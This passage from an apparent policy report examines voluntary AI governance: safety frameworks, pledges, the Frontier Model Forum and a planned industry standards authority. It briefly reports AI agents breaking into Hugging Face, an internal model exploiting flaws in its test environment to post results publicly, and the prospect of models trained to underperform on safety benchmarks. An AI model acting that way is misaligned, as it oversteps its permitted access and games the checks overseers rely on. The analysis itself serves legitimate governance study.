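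Some harms have no suitable defendant. The legal scholar Eric Alston, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026), gives the example of agents that are harmless individually but cause damage when they interact. In other cases, the person behind an agent is anonymous, has no money or lives beyond the court's reach. Alston proposes automatic penalties backed by a bond, so the money is set aside before any harm occurs. Frontier developers are easy to identify, but collecting a judgment from a foreign developer could be much harder than collecting from a domestic one.

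In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. American nuclear utilities already have a mutual insurer that receives INPO's reports. Rival AI developers have less stake in one another's safety than those utilities do, but a mutual would give them one, because each member would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to inspect the other members.

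The mutual could pay out only what its members had put in or promised, so a large enough disaster would still exceed its funds. Some developers would also be reluctant to join, either because they thought themselves safer than their rivals and did not want to pay for the rivals' accidents, or because they planned to cut corners and did not want to be inspected. They could stay out unless a law, a lender or a major customer required membership.

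## Company safety frameworks and the pledges made to governments

Customers and insurers mostly want protection against their own losses, so private rules aimed at preventing disasters have come largely from frontier developers. Most of the big American developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Since 2023, governments have also persuaded developers from several countries to sign joint safety pledges. The pledges carry no penalties, and companies have kept them inconsistently.

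### How a safety framework works

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each danger, OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

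In July 2025, OpenAI applied this threshold to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. The company and outside specialists tested the agent's biological knowledge, including whether it could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High, although the results did not prove that it could help a novice make a weapon.

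Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a model rated High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For ChatGPT agent, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast program picked out conversations about biology, and a slower AI model then judged whether the agent's answer was too dangerous to give. OpenAI could also ban users who kept making dangerous requests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews this sort of evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model and who approved the agent's release.

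This is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't name any ability that a model must not have. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests, judged its own safeguards and made the decision. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and concludes that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to hold back a model when an equally dangerous one is already on sale, but a less careful developer can cause it to lower its standards.

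Safeguards against dangerous customers also do little about an internal model, like the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face break-in.

### One text for companies from several countries

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, though doing so may be more embarrassing if it has made a pledge to a government alongside its competitors. To arrange a pledge, a host government invites companies to agree on a short text, which they all announce together. No legislature has to vote, and a company can sign even when its own government would refuse to. Pledges are therefore the quickest kind of international agreement on AI safety, although the host usually has little power over the foreign companies that sign.

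In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024. Almost all the signatories were American, though Cohere is Canadian and Stability is British.

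The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists eight commitments, beginning with security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Others include labelling AI-generated content, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

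After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which did not amount to withdrawing. But the administration that had obtained the commitments was leaving, and it was no longer clear to whom the companies owed them.

The British and South Korean governments got a wider group to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax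 and 01.AI, signed later.

These companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Zhipu, a Chinese company, made these commitments even though China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul.

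In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade group with state backing. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be open about what their models can and can't do. These commitments overlap a good deal with what Western companies had promised in Washington and Seoul. The biggest gap is that the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that does set "red lines" for intolerable risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings, but other Chinese developers don't have to follow it.

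### Did the companies keep their promises?

Researchers scored all 16 White House signatories on their public disclosures, using a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and the average was 54 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

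A score based on public evidence can't distinguish a company with poor security from one that keeps its security arrangements private, which is often sensible. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also weren't building the most powerful models and may have had less to report. But the 11 scores of zero are a problem even if all of those companies had excellent security, because a public promise is meant to reassure people outside the company. An independent auditor could have checked each company's security and published a conclusion without revealing the details.

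The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. METR counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. All were among the 20 signatories, and none was Chinese. xAI released a draft in time for the French summit and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six.

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, then graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Some of the criteria are probably too demanding while data on AI accidents are so scarce. But SaferAI calculated that a company combining the best features of all the existing frameworks would score 52 per cent, so the top company could have raised its score by about half by copying the others.

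Companies can also disagree with their critics about whether they have broken a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them. The companies that signed the commitments had promised public transparency but had not agreed on a deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides had an arguable case.

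### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind without any government's involvement. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, and it would have had to pause even if its rivals carried on.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one without such a unilateral commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

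The company gave other reasons. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else of the danger. Governments had been slow to act. And it thought a single company could not put in place some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the best-funded state hackers. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

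Kaplan's argument follows the logic of the two-developer game, in which a developer that tests while its rival rushes gets a payoff of 0. It is reasonable if Anthropic's pause would not have led anyone else to slow down. The argument from uncertain tests is weaker, because a developer can deal with uncertainty by assuming the worst. OpenAI did that with ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic itself had done so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

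Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft of the new policy. He thought the change was understandable but took it as a sign that safety methods weren't keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

A harsher criticism is that the old promise was valuable only because keeping it might one day require a sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped it before that happened. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did. In Anthropic's defence, it announced and explained the change. If it had kept the old text and quietly broken it under pressure, outsiders would have been relying on a safeguard that didn't exist.

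### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in came to light, the heads of several AI companies agreed on a one-page pledge at a White House lunch. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed it, as did President Trump. The pledge has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

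According to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. He discussed the idea with the speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner for China's president, then circulated a text before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

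The pledge has four points:

- The company sets up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended).
- It gives an internal team enough power to keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they shouldn't.
- It hires an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
- A committee of its board reviews the reports from the internal and external auditors.

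The second point improves on the 2023 promise to test products before release because it can also apply to internal models. But an internal team needs managers who take its concerns seriously. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident.

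Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it. He also praised the industry's "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the four steps or had previously promised to, and that the signatories conceded it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

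In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in companies policing themselves.

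Zuckerberg's role is a fairly clear example of how regulatory capture could begin, since he wrote rules that his own company would have to follow. But six fierce competitors signed them within about a week of the first conversation. An official draft might well have been stricter and taken a year.

### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the signatories agreed on some with the government's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

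| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say which technical controls it plans to introduce and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The deadlines make the pledge easier to check, because whether a company has an auditor by December 31 is a yes-or-no question, but the public can learn less from them about the quality of the audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies are also due to hire them a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may start without knowing which standards to apply. And because the standards are internal, one company's could be much lower than another's, so a company could fully meet its own standard with controls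 that would fail a competitor's.

The standards authority that the largest developers are planning could fix this last problem by writing a common standard. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it isn't yet known whether a company that misses a deadline will face any consequences.

### Paris and Dumfries House

All six signatories of the Joint Commitment are American, so the commitment is international only because they sell their models abroad. Two other pledges in late 2026 involved companies or hosts outside the United States.

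On 9 November, ten AI companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits for risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement.

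Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions, which suggests that the US government was interested but didn't want to commit. The outcome also shows the limits of inviting companies to sign without their governments. Macron got Microsoft's signature but not Google's, although Google had signed Trump's accord and Microsoft had declined to.

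King Charles began the other effort in September by inviting AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs policy conferences, led confidential talks over the next two months and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. Participating companies included Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

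It is unclear whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to people who contributed to the principles, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. A principle such as "prudence at the frontier" would be hard to break, because a company could call any release prudent.

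John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would have to put them into practice. He suggested making clear who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life and making sure people can intervene when something goes wrong. Those ideas would be much easier to audit than the principles.

### Do pledges cost anything?

A sceptic would say that companies sign pledges because they lose nothing by doing so. In the two-developer game, a promise changes nothing unless it raises the chance or the size of a penalty, and these texts contain no penalties. Companies can promise what they already do and then get credit for being responsible. If the promise becomes inconvenient, they can rewrite it, as Anthropic did. A pledge could do harm if it persuaded legislators that they didn't need to act. The Joint Commitment might already be doing this,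 since Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

A common argument for voluntary pledges is that they create expectations that others can then enforce. The strongest evidence for this is in legislation. In 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. Legislators would have found these rules much harder to write, and companies would have opposed them more strongly, if most of the leading developers hadn't already had frameworks. Of the 12 frameworks METR counted, only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind existed before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there probably helped spread the practice that California later made compulsory.

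Journalists and politicians have also used pledges. The British parliamentarians had no power over when Google published its safety reports, but they could point to a document it had signed. It is hard to say how much this hurt the company. Google had published its report months before the parliamentarians sent their letter, so the letter could at most have affected how the company handled later models.

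There is much less evidence that pledges matter in court. A judge could use a shared promise as a guide to reasonable care, as with an industry standard. American consumer-protection law also lets the Federal Trade Commission pursue companies that deceive the public, which might include one that advertised a safety promise while breaking it. But after the White House lunch, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left the commission out. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident alleges that the company broke a California computer-access law, which would apply whether or not OpenAI had made a pledge.

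If courts and regulators started to enforce promises, companies would have a reason to promise less. California's law lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing", which would reduce its legal risk without making its models any safer. This is a good argument for setting some minimum requirements in the law, instead of only requiring companies to keep the promises they choose to make.

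Pledges seem useful, mainly because companies can make them quickly and legislators can build on them. They are more useful when they set a deadline and require companies to publish something, as the Seoul commitments did. But the pressure to keep them is mostly local, which limits their value as international agreements. Google had to answer to British politicians and an English-speaking press. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the same commitments and, by METR's count, had published no framework ten months after the deadline, but they faced far less criticism.

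## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The pledges to governments left each company to write its own safety standards. Two private bodies might give the largest American developers common ones. The Frontier Model Forum has published shared methods for testing models since 2023, but it cannot make its members use them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create the second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules and approve auditors. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it, which could eventually have allowed the authority to keep a dangerous model off the American market. By September 2026, they were planning to go ahead without the government.

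### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June, its executive director named the same six members to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six are American, and xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere and every Chinese developer are absent.

Weaker technology probably doesn't explain all of these absences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can qualify. But an applicant also has to document its safety record and show that it intends to contribute, and no law or contract requires a company to apply.

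The Forum works on biological risks, hacking, the security of AI models themselves, and safety frameworks. Its *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. The technical reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds, which safeguards to use, how to work with outside assessors and how to manage the risk of hacking.

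Some of this work deals with problems that a company would find hard to solve alone. A brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological tests into those a developer should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep to itself. Without an agreed rule, a company would look secretive if it published less than its competitors and might help somebody make a weapon if it published more. Another brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on how much biological knowledge a model can have before it needs further tests or stronger safeguards.

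The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that its founders and several philanthropists paid for. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 more in November 2025. One project it supported is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which developers, regulators and academics can use to test models.

The Forum does this useful work on a small budget. Its revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has a budget more than 35 times that amount.

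### The agreement to share threats

In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that gets its model to answer questions about dangerous viruses. The same prompt may work on OpenAI's model, so a warning lets OpenAI block it before somebody malicious tries it. Anthropic gives up very little by sending the warning and can expect similar warnings in return.

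The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. They had also used the shared material to write guidance on requests that could be innocent or dangerous, such as a question about a pathogen. The update gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether members share everything important or only what is convenient. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

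Sharing information also differs from reporting an incident. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as something a company does after the event, within a fixed time and usually to a regulator. The Forum isn't a regulator, and its sharing agreement is voluntary.

### What the Forum cannot do to a member

The Forum's three mandates are to identify good practice, support research and help companies share information. None involves policing members. The board is made up of executives, most of whom work on policy. Each member company has one seat, so any decision to discipline a company would fall to its competitors and the company itself. The board could presumably ask a member to leave, but the remaining companies would then lose its warnings about new threats.

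On 3 June 2026, the Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents. The next month, agents belonging to OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, broke into Hugging Face. The Forum had no inspectors and no way to fine OpenAI. INPO couldn't shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant either, but it repeatedly sent inspectors there and reported to the operator's insurer.

### Hassabis's proposal

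In June 2026, the US government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He had already spent months discussing an alternative with the Trump administration, other developers and European officials.

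On 14 July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee the body, and the AI industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis thought it would need substantial funding to hire first-rate researchers and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. He told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

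Suppose a company in Toronto finishes a new model and wants to sell it in the United States. The standards body would have a set of benchmarks with a threshold, which it would raise regularly as the technology improved. If the model scored below the threshold, the company could release it without review. If it scored above the threshold, the model would count as "Frontier-class" and the company as a "Frontier Lab".

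The company would then give the body access to the model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and for signs that the model deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on anything that affected national security. The developers would help write the tests at first, but Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

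At first, a company could refuse the review or ignore the result. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. This would apply to models from any country, whether closed or open (meaning anyone can download the weights). Companies would also have to work with the body to fix serious flaws discovered after release. If the danger became great enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

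The proposal is more detailed than most of the pledges, but it doesn't specify who would decide when the tests are ready to become compulsory or when a slowdown is necessary. A developer in a hurry might also train its model to do badly on the benchmarks so that it scores just below the frontier threshold, although Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige.

Like other rules about testing before release, the review would miss internal models. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes an internal model at OpenAI that received conflicting instructions about where to post an experiment's results. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its test environment to post the results on GitHub, a public website. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that risks now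 appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

### From a public body to a private one

The proposal was popular at first. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft supported it, Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of most technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version for the White House, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body as it oversees FINRA.

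The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled because too few people in the administration supported it, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

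On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the story, gives four planned functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model
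- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The incident rules could cover internal models, which Hassabis's review would not cover. The work on existing promises could also produce the common standard that the Joint Commitment lacks.

The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some people in the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The administration replaced its original choice for CAISI director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July after about three months.

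The authority's membership and leadership were also unsettled. The planners didn't expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first assessments, but those companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, though the companies planning the authority had not yet approached all the candidates.

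The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December. The latest detailed public accounts were from late September, and none described what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. In October, the AI Security Institute offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### How FINRA works

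FINRA gets its power from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The SEC can block FINRA's rule changes and overturn its penalties.

Suppose a stockbroker in Ohio trades a retired client's savings far too often, to earn more commission. FINRA can demand his firm's records, charge him with misconduct and, after a hearing, fine him or ban him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If a ban is upheld, he can't move to another brokerage, because no member firm may employ him.

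In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably didn't allow a private body to put a company out of business without government review. If an AI body could keep models off the American market, the government would probably need to review those decisions too.

FINRA's record is mixed at best. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one from time to time than to comply. For example, if proper supervision would cost a firm $10 million a year and skimping on it leads to a $15 million fine every third year, the firm saves an average of $5 million a year by skimping.

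Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at big companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it favours the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. In the first year that it could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG used public records to identify at least 13 that deserved the label. Labelling none is hard to defend, even if SLCG may be inclined to find fault because it advises law firms that sue over investments.

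The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing it. The history of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows why that matters. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept trading costs artificially high, and the NASD, over which they had great influence, did little about it. Two economists noticed a suspicious pattern in the prices, and in 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers.

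### What government backing would add

| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government overseer | None | Federal government | None | SEC |
| Board | One executive per member | Mostly independent experts | Not announced | More public than industry members |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary, later compulsory for US sales | Not settled | Compulsory for most firms |
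| Strongest penalty | Probably loss of membership | Exclusion from the US market | Not announced | Expulsion from the industry |

The last row would matter most to a company that would lose something by complying. Suppose a developer's new model fails a safety test and fixing it would take three months. The model would earn $400 million a month in the United States and $200 million a month elsewhere.

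If the developer waits for the fix, it earns $600 million a month for the remaining nine months of the year, or $5.4 billion. If it releases the model at once, a private authority can expel it. Suppose expulsion drives away customers worth $50 million a month. The developer still earns $550 million a month for twelve months, or $6.6 billion, so it earns more by ignoring the authority. Expulsion would have to cost the developer at least $150 million a month, a quarter of its sales, to make waiting the better choice.

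If the law bars models that fail the test from the American market, a developer that ignores a failed test can sell its model only abroad, for $2.4 billion. That gives the developer a strong reason to fix the model.

A private authority could still influence a developer that had less to lose by complying. If the fix took two weeks instead of three months, waiting would cost the developer $300 million, and expulsion would cost it twice as much over the year. The authority could therefore probably get companies to keep better logs or report incidents promptly. It would be least able to enforce its rules when they required a long delay, which is likely to be when a model is most dangerous.

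With three founding members, the authority would also depend more on each member's money than FINRA does. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing one would have little effect on its budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the authority's budget, any of them could threaten to leave and stop paying its share. They could reduce this risk by paying several years' contributions in advance, so that a company couldn't cut the budget after a bad review.

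### The charge of a cartel

Cohere, a Canadian developer, competes with all three founders to sell AI models to businesses. On 13 September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests" they protect.

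A cartel usually means a group of companies that agree to raise prices or restrict supply, and the published plans contain no such agreement. That doesn't settle how far antitrust law would let the companies cooperate. Gomez's stronger point is about control, because whoever writes the tests can choose ones that their own models already pass and can make compliance expensive. If preparing a model for review costs $20 million, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $200 million.

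Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this. It exempts every model below the frontier, so most small companies would pay nothing, and any company could join the frontier group by building a good enough model. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats. But the threshold is valuable to the companies above it. If hospitals and banks bought only from recognised "Frontier Labs", a safe model just below the line could lose sales because it never had the chance to pass.

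The objection applies more strongly to the September plan, because its founders haven't promised an independent board and no government official would review their rules. Companies outside the first round would avoid the cost of the assessments, but they might have no say in standards that could bind them later. Cohere has a commercial interest in complaining, but it signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, so it doesn't seem to object to safety rules in general.

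Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea on different grounds. Both have questioned the need for new AI regulation, and Huang has called warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible. Their companies therefore had reasons to resist the new standards, which they or their customers might have to follow, even if an independent board wrote them.

### Open models

If researchers discover that a closed model helps people make weapons, the developer can change it the same day. A developer can't take back an open model, because thousands of people may already have copies, and some will have removed the safeguards. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities.

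Open models would therefore probably fail a fair safety test more often than closed models with the same abilities. Their developers also couldn't meet the requirement to fix serious flaws after release, at least in copies that people had already downloaded. Defenders of open models can reply that this would benefit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make most of their money from closed models. An open model that customers can run for free seriously threatens that business.

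Open-model developers can also argue for their models on safety grounds. According to a headline in Kahn's newsletter, Hugging Face said it used a Chinese model to fight off the July attack because the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defence. A standards body that tested only a model's potential for harm would miss this kind of benefit. The open-source representatives Hassabis wanted on the board could insist on counting it. But they could do little about the underlying problem that an open release can't be undone, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough.

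### Who would pay, and who would judge

Many critics object to an industry paying for its own oversight. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation "is not viable" because it leads to conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". In *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI calls for a regulator to set the standards, using advice from the government's own analysts and independent researchers as well as from companies.

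An independent board would help, but FINRA's board already has more public than industry members, and critics still accuse FINRA of leniency. Independent experts are also hard to find because AI developers employ or fund so many people in the field. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to the planned authority, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Beth Barnes, another possible adviser, founded METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. Both would bring a great deal of knowledge, but Christiano at least would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

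The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood why Hassabis wanted to start with voluntary reviews, but said there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. The planned authority would partly satisfy him by setting qualifications for auditors. But it has moved further from the compulsory system Hassabis proposed, because the companies now plan to operate without the government.

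The companies' best reply is that nobody else is ready to do the work. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, the executive order had stalled, and CAISI was short of resources. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model, but thinks something like it might be the closest the United States will get under the current administration. An industry body could begin testing within months and give Congress working standards to make compulsory. Similarly, the Seoul commitments spread the use of safety frameworks, which California later required.

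This is a good argument for starting, but the new body, like the pledges, could make Congress feel less need to act. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating another organisation. Three of the Forum's members are now planning one. It would be easier to believe they want the authority to become compulsory if they announced a deadline for asking Congress to give it legal powers.

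### Reaching developers abroad

A private American body could bind a foreign developer directly only if the developer agreed. Mistral, for instance, could sign a contract with the authority, or a French audit firm could qualify under the authority's rules and certify Mistral's models in Paris. American customers could also demand certificates from foreign suppliers. But a developer with few American customers would have little reason to accept inspection by its competitors' organisation.

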